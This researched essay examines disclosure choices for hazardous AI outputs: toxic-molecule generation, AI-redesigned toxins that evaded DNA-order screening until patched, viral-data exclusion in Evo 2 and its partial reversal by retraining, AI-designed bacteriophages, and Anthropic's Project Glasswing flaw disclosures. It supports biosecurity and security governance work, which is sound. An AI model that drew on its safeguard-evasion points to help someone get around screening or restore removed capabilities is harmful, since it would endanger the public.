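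It is hard to see how anybody could give Ben Ouagrham-Gormley the proof she asked for. The only conclusive test would be to make some of the molecules and find out whether they were as poisonous as predicted, and the authors were right not to do that. Ekins answers that the known weapons on the list were enough to make the point. Governments will probably have to decide what to do about such software without that proof.

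The other main complaint was about publicity. According to von Csefalvay, almost everyone who designs drugs by computer already knew that the software could be made to design toxic molecules. If so, specialists learned very little from the commentary, but a far larger audience learned where to look, which makes it an attention hazard. He also feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that obstructed honest chemists without stopping a determined government. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* collected some of the coverage, including one writer's fear of an attack "unlike any chemical attack we have seen before".

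### Whether they were right to publish

The commentary's authors briefed the White House science office, and the OPCW's advisers were still citing the study four years later. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. The authors had worked in the field for years without thinking about this kind of misuse, which suggests that von Csefalvay overestimated how many of their colleagues had. In July they followed the commentary with a letter to the same journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022).

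The harms are harder to measure. Nobody seems to have publicly linked an attack or a weapons project to the commentary, but as with the bird flu papers, that is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe. A government that used the idea would hide it, though one with its own chemists could also have thought of it on its own. The people most likely to have learned something useful were those with some skill who had never considered the idea, and they would still have had to do all the laboratory work.

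The researchers could have warned drug companies and governments privately first. They had in effect tried this at the Swiss conference, but the audience there already worried about weapons, and the software developers who needed the warning did not attend. A private warning to the hundreds of companies in the field would soon have leaked. The researchers might instead have published without the figure of 40,000, which attracted journalists but was of little use to developers. A less striking commentary would have carried less risk, but perhaps nobody would have read it.

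On balance, the decision to publish the warning but not the list seems right. Withholding the list had a drawback, because a poison can lead to a medicine. A First World War chemical weapon led to drugs for leukaemia and lymphoma, as Asimov Press recounts, and Ekins thinks the exercise could help chemists keep a molecule's medical benefits while removing its toxicity. But the drawback is small, because researchers who want a medicine can search for one directly.

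### What chemists have done since

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" recommended codes of conduct, better ethics training for students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and limits on access to the software. A developer could check users' credentials before giving them access, or offer an interface that capped how many molecules each user could generate. Such limits would do little about the tools of 2022, which Ekins said were already available to everyone, but they could matter for more capable tools.

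Some developers now take precautions. *BatGPT-Chem*, a 2025 chemistry model, was trained after entries matching known toxic, addictive and explosive substances, 0.0002% of the total, were removed from its data. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 drug-design program, filters its results for predicted toxicity, and its developers promise to build safety limits into the models they release. Removing known hazards from the data offers limited protection, because the software in the 2022 exercise produced chemical weapons that were not in its data.

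*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) considers withholding some chemical data from model training. It distinguishes ordinary people, who lack the skills and equipment to do much with a model, from small committed groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and from governments, which may be able to rebuild the missing data. Censorship is therefore most likely to hinder the small groups, but it would also deprive honest researchers of data they could use to predict toxicity and avoid it.

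The OPCW's 15 advisers on AI worked throughout 2025 and reported in March 2026. They want companies that sell chemical-design software to consider checking who their users are, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. They also recommend that the OPCW keep a list of these companies, draw up warning signs of misuse and work with scientific publishers. The advisers acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so these measures depend on persuasion. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report and asked for outside experts and civil society to take part in the next steps. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also welcomed the advisers' recommendations on emerging technologies.

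Chemists do not seem to have a rule on when someone may release a list of computer-generated molecules. The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which the OPCW helped to develop, promote responsible chemistry in general. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, but whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on its intended purpose, so someone who posted a million untested molecules out of carelessness, or to block patents, might well not violate it.

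The OPCW may soon face the question too. Its advisers recommend exploring the use of AI to map molecules similar to known chemical weapons, so that inspectors can prepare for new threats. This would produce a list much like the company's, but probably more accurate. Inspectors could use the list to improve their detectors while keeping it secret. But the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals are public, so governments could not add a molecule to them without revealing that they consider it a threat. They could instead add a broad family of chemicals, which would reveal less to an attacker but subject more harmless products to controls.

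## AI-designed proteins and genomes released in part

The drug company in North Carolina published a warning but kept its whole list secret. Biologists who work with AI-designed proteins and genomes have tried to publish much more, holding back only what would help someone do harm. One team set up a system to vet people who request its withheld data. Another removed dangerous viruses from a model's training data and gave the model away, and a third designed only viruses that cannot infect people.

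### A gap in DNA screening

To make a protein designed on a computer, people usually order the matching DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies check orders for sequences that could yield something dangerous. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began studying whether someone could use AI protein design tools to produce versions of toxic proteins that the checks would miss. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that this was possible. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

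The study started with a single toxin and grew to 72 proteins. James Diggans, a co-author from the DNA synthesis industry, said in a Microsoft podcast that 62 were toxins already under export controls or of similar concern and ten came from viruses. Wittmann put the number of redesigned versions at about 70,000.

The team borrowed its procedure from software security. It briefed the White House science office, where a biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. For ten months the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials. In July 2024 it told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, about the flaw and where to get updated screening software. It posted a preprint that December, and *Science* published the full paper by Wittmann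 and colleagues in October 2025.

Before the update, some screening tools flagged hardly any of the redesigned proteins that looked most likely to work. Afterwards, the tools caught about 97% of that group on average, according to the *Science* paper. But how likely a protein was to work was a computer prediction, and the percentage doesn't measure how many of the missed designs would have harmed anyone.

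By Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, this case is closer to a software flaw than to the bird flu papers. A fairly small number of companies could install the fix, and they did so before the public heard of the problem. But the fix may not last as well as a software patch, because it has to keep up with design tools that are still improving. Diggans pointed out that the tools in the study were two years old when the paper appeared, and he would like the study repeated every six months.

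Screening will become harder as tools design proteins that look less like anything in nature. A company would have to work out what an unfamiliar protein does before deciding whether to make it. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting such proteins is a significant future challenge, and that someone might create a harmful one by accident.

The makers of screening tools now expect more of these reports. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes the SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 whose members have responded together to the Microsoft study and at least one other. A weakness in one screening tool often appears in others, so telling a single supplier is not enough. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on those in cybersecurity and is setting up a permanent working group.

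### How IBBIS vets a request

Screening companies had patched the original flaw within a week or two. Wittmann said that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted everything published so that others could build on the work, and some feared that attackers would use it as a guide. The team left the more sensitive details out of its manuscript, but the reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of them.

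The authors chose managed access. They gave the withheld material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes as an independent body based in Geneva.

1. The authors sorted the material by how much easier it would make things for someone with bad intentions, compared with starting from public tools. One tier holds the redesigned sequences. A more sensitive tier also records whether the screening tools caught each one, and the most sensitive holds the code.
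2. A researcher who wants any of it applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an affiliation and the intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that the rules concern "not what gets you in but what gets you out", so most people with a reason to ask should succeed. An applicant without a recognisable institution can explain why.
4. If the committee refuses, it tells the applicant its reasons, and the applicant can dispute them.
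5. A successful applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise of non-disclosure, and then receives it.

Recording which sequences got past a screening tool makes the data more sensitive, because an attacker who obtained it could skip much of the searching.

Comparing the material with what was already public also let the authors release more than they had planned. Alexanian said the 2025 paper included much information that the 2024 preprint had left out. People who had read earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity told her this paper was more convincing because it contained data.

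According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft has provided an endowment to pay for the scheme in perpetuity. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard.

In 2012 the American government could not produce a system for sharing the redacted bird flu papers. Sharing the screening study's withheld data was easier because few people needed it and no country's outbreak response depended on it. The researchers also designed the sharing system themselves before publication, so the editors could judge an actual system rather than a promise to build one.

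An expert board could not have read 70,000 sequences one at a time, so the authors graded whole categories of material and left IBBIS to vet the people who requested it. A publisher with a million candidates could do the same, although this would restrict access to many harmless entries along with the hazardous ones.

The scheme still depends on people keeping their word. IBBIS can refuse a careless applicant's next request, but it cannot retrieve copied files. Nor can it stop a skilled person from repeating the work, because the design tools are open source. The scheme probably mostly slows people who could use a finished data set but could not assemble the tools to make one. It is unclear how many researchers have applied or been refused, so most of the evidence that the scheme works comes from the people who built it.

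### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

Vetting is possible only while someone controls the material. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, gave up that control when it released Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from over 128,000 genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that the team is sharing the training data, code and weights. This lets any biologist use the model to study, for example, which changes to a gene are likely to matter. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents the scientific case for the model in *Nature*.

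The team's main precaution was to remove viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the training data to reduce the potential for misuse. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that the finished model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The team intended this, but it also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to develop treatments.

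Excluding data from a model's training leaves users much less to extract than training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses may still contain the knowledge, and users who have the weights can often retrieve it. But anyone with a copy of the model can supply the missing data, and the genomes of many human viruses have been in public databases for years.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the exclusion commendable but said that further training could partly circumvent it. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they said that how easy this would be and how much ability it would restore were "open questions". Black and colleagues provided some early evidence in 2025, when they retrained Evo 2 and found that it became better at some predictions about human viruses. Their experiment tested only prediction, which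 is a long way from designing a working virus, so it shows that retraining can weaken the exclusion but not that it makes the exclusion useless.

It is also unclear what the exclusion prevents. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND asks whether a model would need data on flu viruses to reconstruct a pandemic strain, or could extrapolate from viral genomes in general. If it could extrapolate, developers would have to remove far more data, and honest users would lose far more of the model's capabilities.

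*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that tests done before a model becomes public should account for what the model might gain from additional biological data. Developers who tested only the version on their own computers would measure the safeguard at its strongest, before any user had tried to undo it.

### The same precaution in a hacking model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model it released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

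The precaution cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. The new model was still more than twice as good at the test as the last one, though a reader who heard that Moonshot had cut its hacking skills might think it was weaker.

The most likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Finding and repairing a bug takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one, and developers could not remove that knowledge from a model without making it far less useful to programmers. Human viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology, which may be why excluding them from the training data seems to have had a larger effect in Evo 2. The comparison is rough because one company reported a single hacking score, while biologists measured several kinds of prediction.

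Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so users can train the model further on any data they like, as they can with Evo 2. The 81% may therefore be a minimum.

### Viruses that infect only bacteria

Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used genome models to design whole viruses. They chose bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Doctors hope to use bacteriophages against antibiotic-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Brian Hie, one of the scientists, explained that bacteria can become resistant to a single bacteriophage, but a mixture of several would be harder to resist.

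The models generated about 700,000 candidate genomes, based on a well-studied virus that attacks the bacterium *E. coli*. The team built the 285 most promising, and 16 produced working viruses. In *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, Schneier (2026) quotes a news report that some of these viruses attacked the bacteria more effectively than the original. Together, the new viruses could also kill strains that had become resistant to the original.

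The team built only the designs that looked best, and one in 18 of those worked. Nobody knows how many of the other 699,715 would have worked, because the team didn't test them.

The safety of the work depended on the scientists' choice to start from a virus that cannot infect people and to use models that had not been trained on viruses that can. In *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, Pappas writes that the results were also more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages, but that the precautions were largely voluntary. Another laboratory could choose a different starting point. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks nobody should extend the method to viruses of more complex organisms without safeguards.

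The timing of publication also limited how others could respond. The scientists made the method public in a preprint in September 2025. Inglesby and Hanke's call for stronger oversight appeared some eleven months later, alongside the paper's publication in *Science* in August 2026.

*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, questions whether the viruses were new. The blogger compares the achievement to a model reading a famous poem many times and then producing a slightly altered version, and also doubts the medical benefit. On this view, the experiment is less impressive than the headlines suggest, and so less alarming, but the blogger still urges scientists to stop while they are ahead.

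That criticism has some merit, since the team gave its models a natural virus as an example and the results resembled it. But similarity to a known virus is reassuring mainly when that virus is harmless, and a small change to a virus can matter a great deal. The AI-designed viruses differ from the natural one in a meaningful way because they can overcome bacterial resistance.

### Why a list matters less once the tool is public

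If the Stanford team had published its model, keeping all 700,000 candidates secret would have protected very little, since anyone with enough computing power could have generated another 700,000.

Keeping the test results secret would have given more protection. Someone who started again with the model, and chose candidates as well as the team did, would need to build about 18 designs for each one that worked. A good laboratory could do this with modest effort, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone without one. In general, the protection gained by withholding a result produced with a public tool depends on how much work it would take to repeat the testing, so withholding an untested list gives almost none.

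Restrictions on public tools are weak. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, says that most users of powerful biological models, well-intentioned or not, encounter no real guardrails. NTI has built a prototype that checks what users ask protein design tools to work on. This could help when people use a tool through a website, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the check out.

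A licence that forbids misuse offers little more protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The paper recommends that developers assess each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it, with more openness for models shown to be safe. Developers would then make that decision before anyone downloads the model, while they can still change it.

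Some safeguards can still help after a design tool becomes public. A digital genome has to be made into physical DNA, and a DNA company can refuse the order. Making long pieces of DNA and getting them to work in living cells is also still slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. The gap that Microsoft found was so important because safety depends more on screening once the models are freely available.

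### Proposals to grade biological data

If a model's abilities depend partly on its training data, governments could control the most dangerous data instead of the model. In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into levels 0 to 4, modelled on the biosafety levels that keep the most dangerous pathogens in a few secure laboratories. Restrictions would apply to data that could teach a model how to make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. More than 100 researchers endorsed handling such data like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

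In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose matching access to a tool's level of risk and checking that its users are legitimate. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) suggests that universities and other institutions vouch for their researchers, while the model's host screens its outputs and watches for suspicious patterns of use. It argues that both are needed, because identity checks cannot detect someone who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring anonymous users cannot show who was responsible.

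Grading works best on data that nobody has published yet. The genome of a well-known virus will stay in public databases, and in thousands of private copies, whatever level a committee assigns to it. Data from new experiments that measure how changes to a virus affect people could still be controlled, and may be more useful to a design model. But Berke's uncertainty about which data give a model which abilities also applies to these proposals, and a committee that guesses wrong could restrict useful data for no benefit.

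Scientists have also raised more practical objections, including cost. University laboratories build many biological models, and a small group can post its model files on a public server for free. Managed access would require the group to host the model securely and review applications for years after the grant ran out. Hiring and promotion committees have only recently begun to give credit for open software, and they would probably give none for this work.

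EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, proposed that the federal government provide the infrastructure so that each laboratory would not have to build its own. It argues that controls would let agencies combine scattered data that would be too risky to put together in the open. *Know Your Scientist* would save money by relying on the vetting that institutions already do when they hire and supervise researchers. These are reasonable answers, but somebody has to pay for them, and few university laboratories could afford to endow one data set permanently, as Microsoft could.

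Relying on institutions makes the second objection, about fairness, more serious. A researcher at Stanford can quickly prove who she is, but an equally careful researcher in a poor country may work at a small college that the committee doesn't recognise. NTI replies that access should depend on transparent criteria, applied consistently. It adds that a secure online interface could widen access, presumably because users would not need powerful computers of their own.

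CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is building an AI system for pandemic preparedness with managed access. It describes reaching responsible users in every part of the world as a key challenge, and it discussed the problem with the WHO's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. A similar concern helped defeat redaction in 2012. Giving scientists from poorer countries seats on the committees that grade data and review applications would probably reassure them more than published criteria alone.

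Restricting access also makes results harder to reproduce. Scientists trust a result partly because outsiders can check it, and outsiders are less likely to do so if they must first apply, wait and sign an agreement. Vetted researchers can still repeat the work, as Microsoft says of the IBBIS scheme. But if they find a mistake in the restricted material, they may be unable to publish the evidence, so other readers would have to take the correction on trust too. Where possible, researchers can test the same method on harmless proteins and publish everything, which lets anyone check the method, though not the original results.

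These objections are stronger the more data falls into the upper levels. If those levels cover only a few hundred data sets about the most dangerous viruses, most biologists will never have to apply for access. If officials keep adding to the list because nobody wants to be blamed for leaving something out, the burden will spread to ordinary research. Alexanian says policymakers already worry about slowing useful work. Berke thinks US lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, by which time much of the data they would want to restrict may already be public.

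## Thousands of software flaws held back by Project Glasswing

Microsoft's researchers warned DNA companies first, a practice they took from software security, where people have argued for decades about when to reveal a flaw. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to apply this practice to thousands of flaws at once. By November its models had listed nearly 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

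### From secrecy to deadlines

Until the 1990s, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker privately, if they told anyone. Many makers did nothing, because a fix cost money and customers who had never heard of the flaw did not complain. Frustrated researchers began to post full details in public, notably on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. This practice, called full disclosure, embarrassed companies into writing fixes, but it also revealed flaws to attackers while every user was still exposed.

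Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, along with a date on which the details will become public. Secrecy protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the date gives the maker a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose a limit of 90 days when it started in 2014, and many others adopted it.

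The threat to publish has to be credible. In January 2015 Google disclosed a Windows flaw when its 90-day deadline expired, two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch. This infuriated Microsoft, and Tech Brew still cited the dispute eleven years later. Google soon added a short grace period for companies about to release a fix.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and an attacker who reads the full technical details of a flaw can target everyone who has not updated yet. Many finders therefore also wait after a patch comes out before they publish those details.

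### One report from discovery to public notice

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) describes how it handles flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The time limits below apply to reports sent before 2027.

1. A Claude model reports a suspected flaw, and Anthropic adds it to a list of candidates.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends some findings without this check, including to maintainers who ask for them that way.
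3. Anthropic sends the report privately to the project's maintainer, with a suggested patch where it has one. The 90 days start now. If nobody answers within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
4. The maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a patch. One who is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days.
5. The maintainer releases the patch, often with a security advisory that tells users to update.
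6. Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before it publishes the full details. If no patch has appeared by the deadline, it may publish without one.

If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days instead of 90.

The 45 days give users time to install a patch. They give the maintainer no extra time to write one, although people often call them an extension. If a maintainer fixed a flaw on day 14, Anthropic could publish the details on day 59. If the patch came on day 90, the details could wait until day 135, the latest date Anthropic promised.

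The policy's wording is less clear than this. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic promised in one passage to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, and in another to wait 45 days after the patch. The two passages are compatible if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to the full technical account. The 2027 version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has shorter time limits but the same ambiguity.

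### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model so that they could repair their software before others built similar models.

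Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

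Anthropic's testers had reason to worry about a general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that engineers without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. In one test, Anthropic's previous model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

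Anthropic also withheld most of the model's findings. It claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. That share was low partly because testing had begun only weeks earlier and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws to anyone who could fix them.

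On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join the project. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into a broader programme that gives vetted security professionals three levels of access to its newer models.

### How to prove a secret later

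Anthropic used cryptographic commitments so that others could check its claim to be withholding thousands of software flaws. These commitments let someone publish proof of a document now and the document itself later.

The method relies on a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to write a second file that produces the same hash. So Anthropic can publish the hash of its report on a flaw while the flaw is still secret. After the flaw is patched, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can run the hash function on it and compare the result with the published hash. A match proves that Anthropic already had that exact report when it published the hash.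 Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026) compares the hash to the wax seal on an envelope.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes of fifteen documents in April. Some flaws had both a report and an exploit, so the hashes covered only about a dozen of the thousands of claimed discoveries. They acknowledged that a hash does not prove what a file contains, and that the files "could be empty". It is unclear how many of the fifteen documents Anthropic has since revealed.

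In May the company added a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer has received the report. It then also shows severity ratings and, once the disclosure period ends, the project's name and the type of flaw. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and marks any finding it withdraws. Without that promise, a company could publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones.

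The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes because each date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the day the hash first appeared in public. Even a perfect commitment only establishes who knew what and when, and does not help someone who is running the flawed software and has not heard about the flaw.

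### The counts from May to November

Anthropic published its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the dashboard on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told an open-source security mailing list that the company had by then reported 1,596 flaws across 281 projects. By November the number of projects had risen to 680.

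| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (serious only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 (serious only) | 629 |

"Serious" here means that the model, a reviewer or a maintainer rated the flaw high or critical, the top two of four grades.

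In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the patching were already overloaded. The first no longer explains the November figures. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by May, and 12% of all the flaws reported by November. The two groups are not quite comparable, and many of the later reports were recent, but there is no sign that repairs are catching up. Between the updates in late August and early November, the list of candidates grew by about 11,800 and the number of patches by 208.

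Reporting was also slow. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings that went through this review. Some of the others duplicated known flaws, but Anthropic says many were real flaws it had not yet had the capacity to report. Since the deadline runs from the day of the report, nearly 33,000 unreported candidates, real or not, had no deadline.

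Companies that searched their own code moved faster. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers who used one of Anthropic's publicly available models on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could start repairs at once because the people who found the flaws worked for the same company as the people who could fix them. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

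### What happened when the deadlines passed

In April, Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software flaws, projected that more than 3,500 flaws discovered by AI would be public by 5 September. It reasoned that Anthropic's deadlines would start to expire in July and that the last ones from the launch would expire around 5 September. It added that if the flaws did not appear, Anthropic had inflated its claim.

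The actual counts were far lower. Around the start of September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws with 462 advisories. By 2 November the company counted 733 official identifiers: 230 from CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, and 503 from the code-hosting site GitHub. One flaw can have both kinds of identifier, so the number of flaws was smaller. But Sonatype had measured the disclosure period from April for flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, so the shortfall does not show that those flaws did not exist.

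The public saw little change when the first deadlines passed. In early June, Garrity found ten reports more than 90 days old that were still secret, and another 168 were due to reach that age within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August, so nobody could tell from it what had happened to the reports that fell due in July.

Many flaws seem to have stayed unpatched well past the 90-day limit. By 20 August, that limit had passed for all 1,596 reports sent before the dashboard opened, but by November Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total. Even if all of those patches were for these reports, and Anthropic later withdrew some of the reports as duplicates, hundreds probably passed the deadline without a known fix.

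On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding reports of serious flaws past the deadline in its own policy. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the maintainers another 30 days, after which the company will start publishing the reports on its dashboard. It does not give the number of reports.

In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened the deadline for new reports. From 1 January 2027, serious flaws will become public after 30 days and others after 45. Anthropic says that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so they will not stay secret for 90 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws had already passed the 90-day limit, which is three times the new limit for serious flaws.

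Shortening the deadline can help users even though many reports have missed it. If attackers will soon find a flaw anyway, users are better off hearing about it early, because they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks even without a patch. A shorter deadline only helps if Anthropic publishes on time. It had a good reason not to in 2026 and will have the same reason in 2027, because publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws together would hurt the users the policy is meant to protect.

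The new deadlines may also cover fewer reports than they appear to. They exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those. Of the 5,087 reports sent by November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the outside check. If future reports followed the same pattern and nobody at Anthropic reviewed the unchecked ones either, the new deadlines would not apply to most reports.

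### Whether outsiders could check the claims

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May update. He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found it strange that almost none had been patched. He called it a big problem that Anthropic released no details and in effect told people to "trust us". He also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models.

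Secrecy made the argument hard to settle. The security company VulnCheck searched the public catalogue in April and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly tied to Project Glasswing. The count could have been low because the claim was exaggerated or because the flaws were still under embargo. Better evidence came as security firms and maintainers reviewed more of the findings.

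The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. This is strong evidence that the model did not invent most of its findings, but the figure includes flaws that other people had already reported and flaws that a maintainer would not bother to fix. The firms work for Anthropic, and they reviewed the most serious-looking candidates first, so the other 31,000 or so might be confirmed at a lower rate.

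Maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's researcher reports that, of the findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. The outside firms agreed with Claude's ratings in 88% of cases. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules specific to their projects. A maintainer may know, for example, that attackers can rarely reach the faulty code, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to the danger.

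Garrity also complained that Anthropic's figures did not match. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Part of the gap may come from flaws that maintainers had patched too recently for the ledger to name. A delay does not so easily explain why two of Anthropic's lists gave different totals for the same kind of advisory. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reports described the same flaws. It explained the change publicly, but the error suggests that the company had trouble keeping track.

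Mozilla and hundreds of other projects have patched real flaws, and nothing above suggests that the flaws were mostly fictional. No one has yet shown how many of the unreviewed candidates matter.

### The dispute over sharing findings

Organisations that joined Project Glasswing had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that the agreement stopped them from telling others about the flaws they found. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gave the example of a large hospital that learns of a flaw in software that smaller hospitals also use. He thought the large hospital should be free to warn the smaller ones, after appropriate vetting. He urged OpenAI to allow such warnings in its programme for trusted security users.

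Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms in May, so partners may now share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public among the permitted recipients. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements and that Anthropic adapted them as the programme matured.

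Gottheimer credited his letter with the change. But the letter seems to date from 18 May, and Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on about 19 May that Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before. The company may therefore have begun changing course before the letter.

Partners had a sensible reason to want confidentiality, because a bank does not want strangers to know which of its systems are unpatched. That reason is much weaker for a flaw in software that many organisations share. Telling 500 hospitals about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, but it also lets the hospitals take precautions before a patch is ready. The revised terms let whoever found the flaw decide whether to warn others, which seems better than a contract that forbids every warning.

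Gottheimer also complained that Anthropic had limited the project to about forty companies and left out many organisations, large and small, with software flaws of their own. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, considered it responsible to withhold the model but added that this also gave a commercial advantage to Anthropic and the security vendors with early access. Vendors will find it easier to win customers if they can test their products with the best model before their competitors can.

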